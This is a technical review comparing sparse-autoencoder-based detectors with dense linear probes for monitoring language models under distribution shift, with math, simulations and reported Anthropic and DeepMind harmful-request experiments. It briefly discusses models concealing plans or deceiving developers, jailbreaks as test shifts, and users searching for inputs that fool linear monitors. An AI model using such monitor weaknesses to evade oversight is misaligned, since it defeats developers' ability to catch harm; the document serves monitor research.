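# Do interpretability-based detectors generalize better out of distribution than supervised probes?

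## What the detectors are and what is claimed for them

Companies that run large language models often want an automatic check that takes little compute and can tell them whether a user is asking for help with a crime, or whether the model is lying. The check can examine the text or the model's internal state, which is the set of numbers it computes on the way to an answer. A detector is any procedure that takes an input, an output or an internal state and returns a score for a property such as harmful intent or deception.

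The standard detector built from a model's internals is a probe, a simple classifier fitted to the model's internal numbers using labelled examples. Interpretability research tries to break those numbers into parts that a person can understand, which a detector can then use instead. Some researchers expected these detectors to keep working on inputs unlike their training data, where ordinary probes would fail.

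### Activations and the dense probe

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives 4,096 entries as a typical length for these vectors. A single entry rarely means anything on its own.

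A dense probe is a simple classifier that uses every entry. Usually it is logistic regression:

score = σ(w · x + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

x is the activation vector, w holds one weight per entry, and b is a constant. The product w · x multiplies each entry by its weight and adds up the results, and σ maps the total to a score between 0 and 1. To train the probe, researchers run the language model on prompts with known labels and record the activations. They then adjust w and b, leaving the model unchanged, until the scores fit the labels, usually with a penalty on large weights.

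A prompt has many tokens, so researchers have to choose which ones a detector reads. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, mostly used the last token, by which point the model has processed the whole prompt. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tried a fixed position near the end of the user's turn and also pooling, which combines values from many tokens into one, in their case by taking the maximum. A comparison is unfair if it pools well for one detector and badly for the other.

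### Sparse autoencoders and their latents

Many interpretability researchers think that a model represents concepts as directions in the space of activations, and that it packs in far more concepts than the vector has entries. They call this crowding superposition. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to undo it, and it trains without labels. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe the version that Anthropic applied to its model Claude 3 Sonnet. An encoder first turns the activation x into a list of activities, one for each unit i of a large dictionary:

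fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

A decoder then rebuilds the activation. Each unit has a direction dᵢ, and the decoder adds up these directions in proportion to the activities:

x̂ = d₀ + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

The gap between x and x̂ is the reconstruction error. Training adjusts both halves to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

averaged over a great many tokens. The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding. The second puts a price on activity, which pushes most of the fᵢ to exactly zero, and the few that survive make up the sparse code. Details differ between SAEs. Those of *Gemma Scope* (2024), which Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 models, learn a separate threshold for each unit, set anything below it to zero, and penalise the number of active units directly.

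Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million units. On average, fewer than 300 units were active on a given token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the original activations. A dense probe can still use the remaining variance, up to 35%, but a detector restricted to the dictionary's units cannot. In the largest dictionary, roughly 65% of the units were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

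Each unit of the dictionary is called a latent. Researchers often call it a "feature", but *Gemma Scope* keeps that word for whatever the language model itself represents. The distinction matters here because a latent is an SAE's estimate of a feature, and the estimate may be poor.

Another language model writes the descriptions of most latents. Researchers give it the passages on which a latent is most active, and it writes a phrase that fits them, such as "references to the Golden Gate Bridge". The phrase can be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a latent described as "names of researchers and scientific authors" picked out Italian subjects almost perfectly. Even when the description is good, the latent may stay inactive in some passages where the concept is present, and a detector built on it would miss those cases. Templeton and colleagues showed, for a handful of latents, that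 strong activity nearly always came with the described concept, but they had more difficulty measuring how reliably a latent becomes active when the concept is present.

### Detectors built on latents

An SAE probe is a supervised classifier trained on latents instead of raw activations. A k-sparse probe is an SAE probe that may use only k latents. Kantamneni and colleagues chose the k latents whose average activity differed most between the positive and negative training examples. They then fitted a logistic regression to those latents, with k = 16 for probes that a person could easily read and k = 128 for performance. Smith and colleagues used as few as one latent.

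A detector can be both interpretability-based and supervised. An SAE probe picks and weights its latents using the same labels a dense probe is trained on; only its dictionary is learned from unlabelled data. SAE probes belong to a wider family of feature-based detectors, which includes any detector whose inputs are interpretable features. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, for example, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues also trained decision trees that check whether one latent is active, then another. Mechanistic detection is a more ambitious approach that starts from an account of how the model produces a behaviour and flags the cases where that account does not hold.

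A toy example shows one prompt going through both kinds of probe. Suppose that activations have only two entries and that the dictionary has three latents:

- "entry without permission", with direction (0.8, −0.6)
- "questions", with direction (0.6, 0.8)
- "recipes", with direction (−1, 0)

The encoder multiplies the activation by each direction and subtracts 0.1. The prompt "Explain how to get into my neighbour's flat while she is away" has the activation (1.6, −1.2).

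A dense probe with weights (0.4, −2.8) and constant −1 computes 0.4 × 1.6 + 2.8 × 1.2 − 1 = 3.0 on the input (1.6, −1.2), and σ(3.0) is 0.95.

For the SAE probe, the encoder first computes the latent for entry without permission as 0.8 × 1.6 + 0.6 × 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.9. It sets the other two latents to zero because their values are negative, so the sparse code is (1.9, 0, 0). The decoder would reconstruct the activation as (1.52, −1.14), with an error of 0.1. A 1-sparse probe on the first latent, with weight 2 and constant −0.8, computes 2 × 1.9 − 0.8 = 3.0, which also gives a score of 0.95.

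The two detectors agree on the prompt. The SAE probe's score can be traced to one named latent, but a person can't interpret the other detector's weights (0.4, −2.8).

### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a detector and the data it is later used on. The shifted data are called out-of-distribution (OOD). The term covers shifts that vary widely in how hard they are for a detector to handle.

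The mildest distribution shift is new wording or a new language, which changes the form of the text but not what the detector should find. Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes to recognise English text containing the phrase "living room" and tested them on French. Bricken and colleagues translated their test prompts into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, and into base64, which encodes text as letters and digits.

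Another kind of shift is a new combination of familiar concepts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues define it as a case where the training data contain concepts 1 and 2 together, and 2 and 3 together, while the test data contain 1 and 3 together. For example, a detector might be trained on harmful requests in plain language and harmless requests inside role-play, then be given a harmful request inside role-play. The test that Smith and colleagues built is partly of this kind. They trained on requests wrapped in some types of jailbreak (wording meant to get a model to comply with what it would otherwise refuse) and tested on other types. They also drew the test requests from different datasets, so their shift mixes new combinations with new wording.

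The hardest shift for a detector is to a new kind of behaviour. A deception detector trained on a model instructed to lie about simple facts may later have to judge a model that conceals a plan without being told to. The two cases may not share an internal pattern. Templeton and colleagues raise a related concern, that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things, and a latent for deception might reflect only the knowledge. Researchers can quickly translate a dataset into another language, but they can't collect natural examples of a behaviour that no one has yet observed.

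### Measuring a detector

A detector gives each case a score and flags those that score above a threshold set by an operator. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, and the true positive rate is the share of harmful cases it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare detectors without fixing a threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the chance that the detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

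A detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless at the false positive rate an operator will accept. For example, a service might receive a million harmless prompts and 100 harmful ones a day, and its operator might accept a false positive rate of 0.1%, or 1,000 false alarms a day. A detector that ranks 98% of the harmless prompts below every harmful one, and the other 2% above every harmful one, has an AUROC of 0.98. At the operator's limit, it flags 1,000 harmless prompts and no harmful ones. If the operator lowers the threshold far enough to catch all 100 harmful prompts, the detector also flags 20,000 harmless ones, and only one flag in 201 is correct.

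Another detector might rank 90 of the 100 harmful prompts above every harmless one and scatter the other ten at random among the harmless ones. Its AUROC would be only 0.95, but it would catch at least 90 of the 100 within the operator's limit. An operator who compared the two detectors by AUROC alone would therefore choose the wrong one.

Distribution shift can also make a detector miss more harmful prompts without changing its AUROC. If a change of wording lowers every score by the same amount, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same. But the operator chose the threshold using the old scores, so some harmful prompts that would have scored above it now score below it.

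### The claim

Smith and colleagues divide what a probe can learn from its training set into noise, spurious correlations and true signal. Noise is specific to the individual training examples, and enough data removes its effect. A spurious correlation predicts the label throughout the training distribution but not outside it. For example, in an early version of their own data, only the harmless prompts contained questions. True signal predicts the label both inside and outside the training distribution.

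The claim under test is that, given the same model and labelled training data, a detector built on features the model itself uses will respond less to incidental patterns in that data than a dense probe will, and will therefore perform better on shifted data.

Suppose the training set in the toy example had the same flaw. The user now asks, "How would I get into my neighbour's flat while she is away?", and the activation becomes (2.2, −0.4). The dense probe's weights are effectively +2 per unit of entry without permission and −2 per unit of question, so its score falls from 0.95 to 0.73. The 1-sparse probe's one latent is still 1.9, so its score stays at 0.95. With a threshold of 0.9, only the 1-sparse probe catches the reworded request. But the example assumes what the claim has to establish: that a latent for the right concept exists, that it activates equally on both wordings, and that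 the selection rule picks it and not the latent for questions.

The claim is that interpretability-based detectors perform better than supervised probes on shifted data. Smith and colleagues did not expect SAE probes to outperform dense probes on the training distribution, where dense probes have the advantage. The claim compares how well the detectors perform after the shift rather than how much their performance drops, so a detector whose AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.78 still does worse than one whose AUROC falls from 0.99 to 0.90.

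Several weaker claims often accompany this one and can be true even if it is false. A person can inspect a detector built on latents more easily than a list of 4,096 weights. A trained dictionary supplies millions of candidate directions, and Templeton and colleagues point out that finding a relevant one may take only a few prompts, whereas a probe can require a dataset built for the purpose. Latents may also help researchers find flaws in their data. Anthropic's earlier *Decomposing language models into understandable components* expressed the hope of monitoring model behaviour "from the inside", which a dense probe also does.

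Bricken and colleagues wrote in an October 2024 note that Anthropic's interpretability team had theorised better classifiers as one of the uses of features. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose transfer to unfamiliar prompts as a task because they thought SAEs might have an advantage there.

Out-of-distribution generalization matters because the training data lacks some of the cases a detector needs to catch. Users invent new jailbreaks after a detector is deployed, and if a model successfully deceives its developers, they have no labelled examples of that deception. Templeton and colleagues hope that interpretability could be a "test set for safety", a way to tell whether a model that looks safe in training will be safe in deployment, but they add that this requires the analysis to hold off-distribution. Until real cases turn up, developers have to train detectors on stand-ins,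 such as lies told on instruction, and a detector is useful only to the extent that it generalizes from these to real cases.

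## Theoretical arguments for and against better generalization

### The inductive-bias argument

The argument for feature-based detectors starts from the premise that everything a probe learns is noise, spurious correlation or true signal. With enough training data, noise can be ignored when comparing probes. Smith and colleagues found that dense probes, and SAE probes with enough latents, classified held-out data from the training distribution almost perfectly. If one kind of probe then does better on shifted data, it must be relying more on true signal and less on spurious correlations.

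If every harmful prompt in the training set is an instruction and every harmless one is a question, a probe for harm and a probe for instructions fit the labels equally well. The probe that training produces depends on the method's inductive bias, its tendency to select some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights tends to spread its weight over every direction that helps predict the label, while a k-sparse probe can use only k latents.

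An SAE probe should rely less on spurious cues than a dense probe does. A dense probe with 4,096 weights can combine hundreds of faint cues, such as small differences in punctuation or vocabulary between two datasets, into a confident score. A probe on five SAE latents can use only five patterns. If the dictionary has a latent for the target concept, and that latent predicts the labels better than any of the faint cues do, the selection rule will pick it and leave the cues out.

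In a simple example, whether a 1-sparse probe generalizes better than a dense one depends on which feature it selects. Let s be +1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones, and let q be a spurious cue that equals s throughout training but becomes random after the shift. Under a penalty on squared weights, the dense probe weights s and q equally, because equal weights minimize the penalty for a given total. After the shift, its score is proportional to s + q. Harmful prompts score 2 or 0 and harmless ones 0 or −2, so a quarter of the pairs are ties and the AUROC, with ties counted as half, is 0.875. A 1-sparse probe gets 1.0 if it picks s and 0.5 if it picks q. If it picks at random, it averages 0.75, which is worse than the dense probe. To do better on average, it must pick s more than three-quarters of the time.

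The example has only one cue, which is as strong as the concept. If there were many weak cues instead, the sparse probe would almost always pick the concept while the dense probe would still use the cues, so the comparison would favour the sparse probe.

### What the argument takes for granted

The target concept has to be a simple function of a few latents. Smith and colleagues assumed that harmful intent was a fairly short logical expression over basic concepts. Some of these concepts would cause the label, such as danger or violence, and others would only correlate with it, such as phrasing typical of people trying to do harm. But people decide what counts as harmful in a dataset, and their definition may not match any short expression over the model's own concepts.

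A commenter on their post imagined a model with a concept of "schmarmful" intent that has a 0.98 correlation with the benchmark's version of harmful intent. A sparse probe would use the latent for that concept and add a few others to handle the remaining cases, and there is no reason to expect those additions to work better after a distribution shift than a dense probe's weights. The commenter suggested testing detectors instead on how well they predict the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request when it has read only part of it. An SAE that had found the model's concepts should do well on this test even if those concepts differ from the benchmark's.

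The dictionary also has to contain the right latents. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives some theoretical grounds for hoping that it can. The paper assumes that every activation is exactly Az, where A is the true dictionary and z is a list of activities, at most K of which are above zero. It also assumes that the data cover every combination of features. Suppose another dictionary describes the same activations, and it can't be made smaller without lengthening its descriptions, nor can its descriptions be shortened without making it larger. That dictionary must either be the true one or use at least 2K features on some input. Under these conditions, a method that looks for small dictionaries and short descriptions has a well-defined target.

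Real SAEs fall short of these conditions. Their reconstructions are inexact, often by a wide margin, and training may not find the best dictionary even when it is provably unique. The condition on combinations applies to the text used to train the SAE, which is usually far more varied than the labelled examples used to train a probe. This makes the condition easier to meet, but no body of text is likely to contain every combination of a million concepts.

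The argument also depends on spurious patterns being harder to express in latents than the true signal, and nothing in SAE training ensures this. A frequent, clear-cut pattern tends to get a latent whether or not it is related to harm. In the flawed early data that Smith and colleagues used, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts appeared to respond to question marks, and a 1-sparse probe could have based its whole score on that latent.

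A person who reads the descriptions could reject that latent. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who replied to the post, thinks much of the value of interpretability lies in cases like this, where developers can't collect data that separate the process they want from the one they don't. One of his examples is distinguishing a model that reports what it thinks is correct from one that reports what the human thinks is correct. Another participant doubted that the problem would arise in practice if developers put as much effort into their data as they would into interpretability. The advantage Marks describes comes from a person's judgement about latents, so it isn't evidence that sparsity alone makes a probe more likely to learn the true signal when both detectors have the same labels and nobody intervenes.

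Smith and colleagues are no longer very confident in the argument. They later wrote that they were "a lot more confused" about whether even an optimal SAE should beat dense probes on shifted data.

### Information loss

An SAE computes its code from the activation and nothing else, so the code can't contain information about the label that the activation lacks. In information theory this is the data-processing inequality:

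I(label; code) ≤ I(label; activation)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The inequality holds on shifted data as well as on the training distribution, and it looks like a decisive point for the dense probe.

The argument from the data processing inequality is weaker than it seems, because the inequality only limits the best detector that could be built with unlimited labels from the distribution where the detector will be used. A dense probe is trained on limited labels from a different distribution, and some of the extra information in the activation can mislead it. In the toy example of the previous section, the dense probe would have done better on the output of an SAE that discarded all information about whether a prompt was a question and kept everything about entry without permission.

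An SAE's effect on generalization depends on which information it discards. Training pushes it to drop whatever contributes least to reconstruction on average, which has no particular connection to whether that information is spurious. Safety detectors often look for rare or faint concepts, which contribute little to average reconstruction error, so if anything the SAE probably discards more useful signal than spurious information. Smith and colleagues found that probes trained on SAE reconstructions transferred somewhat worse than probes trained on the raw activations.

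### Whether an SAE probe is a restricted linear probe

The commenter who proposed "schmarmful" intent also objected that, because latents are "basically linear", an SAE probe can learn only a subset of the functions that a dense probe can, and so starts with a big disadvantage.

A dense probe can match any probe that thresholds a single latent. The latent's activity is max(0, e · x + c), which never falls as e · x rises, so flagging activities above some threshold is the same as flagging values of e · x above some other threshold. A dense probe can do this by setting its weights to e. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove a more general result in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. If a linear reading followed by a constant and an increasing activation function can separate two groups of activations, then a linear reading with a threshold can separate them too. This argument doesn't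 apply to SAEs that keep only the few largest activities, because each latent's activity then also depends on the others.

The claim fails with two latents. In the toy example's dictionary, "entry without permission" lies along (0.8, −0.6) and "recipes" along (−1, 0). A probe that adds the two activities and flags totals above 1 would flag the activation (1.6, −1.2), where the activities are 1.9 and 0, and the activation (−2, 0), where they are 0 and 1.9. It would not flag their midpoint, (−0.2, −0.6), where each activity is only 0.1. No dense probe can reproduce this, because a linear score at the midpoint is the average of the scores at the two ends, so it is above the threshold whenever both of them are.

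An SAE probe on several latents is a small neural network with one hidden layer, whose hidden weights were fixed during SAE training, without labels. It can learn nonlinear decision boundaries, which a dense probe can't, but a dense probe can use directions missing from the SAE's dictionary. The commenter's conclusion about a built-in disadvantage therefore holds only for the sparsest probes.

The commenter also argued that a dense probe is in some sense optimal when the data are clean, meaning that the positive and negative examples differ only in the target concept. That is plausible, but clean data contain no spurious correlations, and the sparse probe was expected to do better because it would ignore them.

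### Whether the model's own concepts generalize

A perfect SAE would recover the concepts that the model uses, and those concepts may not generalize either. One commenter in a separate forum discussion of the DeepMind results suggested that SAEs do sensibly decompose the model's computation, but into units that don't match human concepts well. Training never optimised the model to have a unit for harmful intent that works on every kind of prompt. The activations could still contain information about harmful intent, spread over many units, and a dense probe could use it.

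The commenter pointed out a testable consequence of this explanation but did not pursue it. If the model relies on a concept that fails on unfamiliar inputs, the model's own performance should drop on those inputs too. If performance doesn't drop, the model must be using other features instead, and a better detector would use those as well.

Another participant objected that language models seldom see the same text twice, so concepts that worked only on familiar text would be little use to them. The first commenter replied that a lack of repetition removes one cause of memorisation but does not itself lead the model to form robust concepts, and that duplicates are common on the internet.

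A third view in the same discussion was that the answer depends on the concept. Choosing "rabbit" to end the next line of a poem is a discrete decision, and the model may well have a distinct direction for it. Harmful intent is more like a running summary of the whole prompt. An SAE with a large dictionary may split such a summary into clusters so fine that they reflect the SAE's training data more than the model. A probe could combine enough of these clusters to fit its training set and still fail on a prompt that belongs to none of them. On this view, feature-based detectors should generalize well for discrete concepts but poorly for diffuse ones, which include many of the properties that safety monitors look for.

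### Linear representation and linear accessibility

The objections so far concern SAEs. Barin-Pacela and colleagues raise a difficulty for dense probes. They write the activation as

y = Wz

where z has one entry for each concept, giving its strength in the current input, and each column of W is the direction the model uses for one concept. When there are more concepts than dimensions, infinitely many different z produce the same y, and no fixed matrix can undo W for all of them. Recovery is possible only if few concepts are present at a time.

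Two statements that researchers often treat as one come apart here. Linear representation means that the activation is a weighted sum of concept directions, as in y = Wz. Linear accessibility means that for each concept i there is a fixed vector bᵢ such that bᵢ · y stays within some small error ε of the concept's true strength zᵢ. A dense probe needs the second property, or at least a threshold version of it. Garg and colleagues prove that the second is more demanding, and the reason is visible when the reading is written out:

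bᵢ · y = zᵢ (bᵢ · Wᵢ) + Σ zⱼ (bᵢ · Wⱼ), summed over the other concepts j

The first term comes from the concept the probe is meant to detect, and the rest is interference from other active concepts. If k concepts are active and each can leak an amount μ into the reading, the total error can reach about kμ, so keeping it within ε requires μ to be at most ε/k. Fitting m directions into a space with overlaps that small takes a number of dimensions proportional to (log m)/μ², or k² log m / ε². A nonlinear method needs only on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions because it can identify the other active concepts and subtract their contributions.

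Barin-Pacela and colleagues compare how many activation dimensions nonlinear and linear recovery need when 100 of a million concepts are active at once, ignoring constant factors. Nonlinear recovery needs 100 × ln(10,000), or about 920. For linear recovery, they use the lower bound that Garg and colleagues proved, (k²/ln k) × ln(m/k), where m is the total number of concepts and k is the number active. This gives (10,000/4.6) × 9.2, or about 20,000. A typical activation has 4,096 dimensions, which is enough for nonlinear recovery but far too few for linear recovery.

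The comparison with 4,096 is less reliable than it looks, because the linear bound has an unknown constant that depends on the tolerated error. A constant of one fifth would reduce 20,000 to 4,000. The bound also covers the worst case, in which one set of linear readings must be accurate for every concept and every possible combination of 100 concepts. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) uses a weaker requirement, in which the combination of concepts is fixed, the directions are drawn at random, and the readings must be accurate with high probability. Leaks with opposite signs then partly cancel, and the sufficient number of dimensions grows with k instead of k².

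Vompa's bound has explicit constants, so it can be evaluated directly. Without noise, (2k/ε²) × ln(2m/δ) dimensions are enough to keep the errors on all m concepts below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. An error limit of ε = 0.5 suits a threshold halfway between an absent concept and a fully present one. However, a monitor for harmful intent only has to read one concept, and the same derivation for a single concept replaces ln(2m/δ) with ln(2/δ).

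| What the decoder must do (a million concepts, 100 active) | Dimensions | Constants included? |
|---|---|---|
| Recover every combination, nonlinear method | about 920 | no |
| Read every concept in every combination, linear method | about 20,000 | no |
| Read every concept in one fixed combination, linear, 99% probability | about 15,300 | yes |
| Read one concept in one fixed combination, linear, 99% probability | about 4,200 | yes |

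The last two figures are sufficient but not necessary, so the true requirement may be lower. Even 4,200 is close to the size of a typical activation, so by this estimate a dense probe for a single concept might work. Smith and colleagues' dense probe ranked prompts almost perfectly after the shift, so harmful intent evidently remained linearly accessible in that case.

Random directions are a strong assumption, and Vompa says that the link to real language models remains speculative. Concepts that often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", may have similar directions, so that each strengthens the reading of the other. This helps on ordinary text but not on "Christmas in July". Deliberate attacks are a worse problem for the typical-case bound, because a user who can try many prompts may find one of the rare combinations that a linear reading gets wrong. The worst-case count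 is more relevant against such a user.

None of this gives an SAE latent an advantage over a dense probe. A standard latent is a linear readout followed by a threshold, and Garg and colleagues show that the bound of order k² also applies to such units. Vompa concludes that standard SAE encoders have the same limits as linear decoding, and suggests that this could explain why they fail on new combinations.

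### A three-concept example

Barin-Pacela and colleagues use an example with three concepts and two dimensions to show how a boundary that is straight in terms of z can bend in terms of y. Each concept has a strength between 0 and 1, at most two are present at once, and the detector has to flag inputs where concept 1's strength, z₁, is above 0.5. The training data pair concept 1 with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, while the test data pair concept 1 with concept 3. The test combination is therefore new, as it would be if a detector's training data included harmful requests and role-play but never the two together.

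One case of their set-up places the directions 120° apart:

W₁ = (2, 0), W₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), W₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The linear probe 0.5y₁ + 0.29y₂, with a threshold of 0.5, classifies the training data perfectly. Its output equals z₁ when concepts 1 and 2 are present. When concepts 2 and 3 are present, its output is −z₃/2, which is never positive and so correctly stays below the threshold.

On the new pair, the same reading equals z₁ − z₃/2. An input with z₁ = 0.8 and z₃ = 0.9 scores 0.35, and the probe misses it. If the strengths are uniformly distributed, the probe misses half of the positive cases but raises no false alarms, so its accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also derive the accuracy for other angles. The reading on the new pair is then z₁ − cz₃, where c depends on the angles, and the accuracy is 1 − c/2 for c up to 0.5 and 0.5 + 1/(8c) for larger c. When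 c is very large, the probe misses nearly every positive case.

More training data of the same kind would not have helped, since the probe already made no mistakes on that data. A different linear probe would not have helped either, because the correct boundary for all three pairs is not a straight line. The correct rule is to flag inputs where 0.5y₁ + 0.29|y₂| exceeds 0.5, and the absolute value puts a kink in the boundary at (1, 0). A nonlinear decoder can follow the kink by first identifying which pair of concepts is present. This is possible here because the three pairs occupy separate wedges of the plane.

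With more concepts, a probe can also rely on spurious correlations. If concept 1 always appears with concept 2 in the training data, features correlated with concept 2 can contribute to the probe's score, and they stop being useful when concept 3 replaces concept 2.

SAEs can also fail to generalize out of distribution. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained SAEs on the two familiar pairs, and even fully supervised versions failed to recover the third pair. When they added a layer of 256 units to the encoder, it recovered the strengths almost perfectly on the training pairs but mapped every point from the new pair to a combination from the training data.

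### Simulations with new combinations

Barin-Pacela and colleagues then scaled the example up to between 50 and 10,000 concepts, with 10 active at a time in the main runs. They used a random matrix to mix the concepts into fewer dimensions, and the label again depended on whether z₁ exceeded 0.5. Concept 1 appeared only alongside concepts from the first half of the list in training, and only alongside concepts from the second half in the shifted test set.

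They compared SAEs and a linear probe on y with sparse coding, an older method that has no encoder. Given a dictionary W, sparse coding searches for the code h that minimises

½‖y − Wh‖² + λ Σ |hᵢ|

and it starts the search from scratch on every input, so the search itself can't become attached to the combinations in a training set. The price is computation. The algorithm they used, FISTA, typically takes 100 to 300 steps per input, where an SAE encoder takes one. To compare the representations fairly, they trained the same kind of logistic classifier on each method's codes.

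With the true dictionary, sparse coding reached an accuracy of about 0.97 on the new combinations at every scale tested, so the activations contained the information needed to generalize. In the settings with up to about 500 concepts where dictionary learning succeeded, sparse coding with a dictionary learned from the data reached 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the linear probe. At larger scales it fell behind the linear probe. SAE codes had no consistent advantage over the raw activations at any scale.

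More data from the training distribution did not solve the SAEs' problem with new combinations of concepts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues varied the training set from 100 to 100,000 examples, with 100 concepts in 47 dimensions. Sparse coding with a learned dictionary reached an accuracy of 0.88 once it had 1,000 examples, against 0.68 for the linear probe. Every SAE variant was less accurate than the linear probe at every training set size.

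To find out whether the SAE's encoder or its dictionary was at fault, they kept the dictionary and replaced the encoder with sparse coding. If the encoder had been the main problem, recovery should have improved greatly. They measured recovery as the average correlation between each true concept and its matched learned unit, where 1 is perfect. For most SAEs, the swap made little difference. In one case, with 5,000 concepts and a well-tuned penalty λ, it raised recovery from about 0.25 to 0.4, while sparse coding with the true dictionary reached about 0.95. The learned directions had the right lengths but pointed the wrong way. At this scale, a standard SAE activated about 120 units when 10 concepts were present, and only about one of those units was correct.

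Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the dictionary is the bottleneck, but in one of their experiments, with 100 concepts, the encoder was the weak part. The SAE that keeps a fixed number of the largest activations learned a good dictionary, whose directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones. Sparse coding with that dictionary gave a recovery of about 0.87 on new combinations. Yet only about half of the units that the SAE's own encoder activated were correct, and its codes still did worse than the linear probe. Vompa added repeated correction steps to the encoder and recovered more of the planted concepts in simulations. On Qwen3-4B, though, replacing the model's activations with reconstructions from his 16-step version disturbed its predictions more than using the ordinary SAE's reconstructions did.

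These simulations conditionally support the original argument. Sparse coding followed by a logistic classifier is a feature-based detector, and it generalized better than the linear probe when its dictionary was good. The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise that the dictionary contains the right latents.

Two features of the design make it hard to say how far real SAEs fall short of that premise. First, the runs with up to 10,000 concepts used only 5,000 training examples, so in the largest runs each concept was active in about five examples. Larger training sets were tested with only 100 concepts, so a shortage of data may explain some of the failure at scale. Second, the simulated SAEs learned from the same restricted combinations as the linear probe, whereas a real SAE learns from broad text in which harmful intent and role-play may well occur together. Both differences make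 the simulated task harder than the real one. However, the simulation may be easier in another respect, because real concepts may not combine linearly as y = Wz assumes.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested their methods on two language models, using eight text-classification datasets. On Pythia-70M, average accuracy was 92.4% for sparse coding with a learned dictionary and 92.2% for both the linear probe and the SAE. On Gemma-2-2B, it was 95.8% for sparse coding, 95.6% for the linear probe and 94.6% for the SAE. The order agrees with the smaller simulations, but sparse coding leads the linear probe by about 0.2 percentage points, and all of these tests are in-distribution. The results show that sparse coding is practical with a dictionary of 16,384 units, but not whether it copes better with new combinations of concepts, because, as Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out, no public benchmark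 of natural text holds back known combinations for testing.

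## Experiments on detecting harmful requests

Two teams compared latents with raw activations for detecting harmful requests and got opposite results on shifted data. In October 2024, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported an AUROC of 0.96 for a classifier on latents and 0.90 for one on raw activations when tested on translated and encoded prompts. In March 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that a dense probe reached 0.999 on new datasets with unfamiliar jailbreaks, and that none of their SAE probes matched it.

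The two experiments differed in the type of harm to be detected, the kind of distribution shift, the SAE's training text and the method of combining tokens. Any of these could explain part of the disagreement between their results.

### Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers

Bricken and colleagues presented their work as preliminary. They trained classifiers on synthetic prompts to separate harmful from harmless prompts related to bioweapons, then tested them on several other synthetic sets and one set written by people. They ran the comparison on a small 18-layer model and on Claude 3 Sonnet, reading activations from the middle layer of each.

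Both classifiers were logistic regressions. The one on latents was trained with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights, which sets most of them to zero, so it used only the latents whose weights remained. The one on raw activations had the usual penalty on squared weights. The team tried reading only the last token of each prompt and also tried taking each latent's maximum over the whole prompt.

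On the synthetic test sets, the max-pooled latents did about as well as raw activations or slightly better. Their largest reported advantage was on the translated and encoded prompts, where the dense probe ranked a harmless prompt above a harmful one in 10% of pairs, compared with 4% for the classifier on latents. The gap was smaller on the original English versions. In one reported example, the dense probe's classification of a harmless question about recovering from pneumonia changed when the question was in heavily abbreviated spelling, while the classifier on latents labelled both versions harmless.

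On the human-written prompts, classifiers using raw activations did slightly better than those using latents. These prompts were also a distribution shift, since the classifiers were trained only on synthetic ones, and arguably the more important shift for a company whose users are people. In Anthropic's study, latents therefore did better under one shift and slightly worse under another.

Bricken and colleagues were not sure why the human-written set was different. They suggested that max-pooling might be the reason, because it gives the classifier about 100 times as many active latents per prompt and so more chances to fit peculiarities of the synthetic data. They also knew that the synthetic data contained spurious correlations. The classifier on latents had learned at least one of them, a link between academic formatting and harmlessness, even though picking a few latents from a large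 dictionary was supposed to make a classifier less prone to this.

The SAE's training data also favoured the latents. The team added extra synthetic biology text, and the 0.96 came from an SAE trained on a 90% biology mix. The extra text improved the classifier on every test set except the human-written one. It needed no labels, so using it is a legitimate strength of the method. But the result applies to an SAE prepared for one topic. A company that monitors for many kinds of harm would have to prepare an SAE for each or find out how much of the advantage remains with a general one.

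The classifier on latents was also sensitive to formatting. If the language model was trained on conversations with labels for the human and the assistant, the data for the SAE and the classifier needed the same labels. Adding them to the classifier's data noticeably improved its performance. The dense probe needed consistent labels too, but an SAE adds one more place where a mismatch can occur.

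### Why pooling could decide the result

Taking a maximum over tokens works much better for latents than for raw activations. Suppose a prompt has two tokens with activations (3, −1) and (−2, 4), and the harmful concept lies along (1, −1). The first token scores 3 + 1 = 4 in that direction and the second scores −2 − 4 = −6, so the concept is present at the first token. A latent for the concept would have activities of about 4 and 0, and their maximum, 4, preserves the signal. Taking the maximum of each raw entry gives (3, 4), which matches neither token and scores −1, so the signal is lost.

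*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) found this pattern on a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Max-pooling substantially improved their SAE probes but made the probes on raw activations worse.

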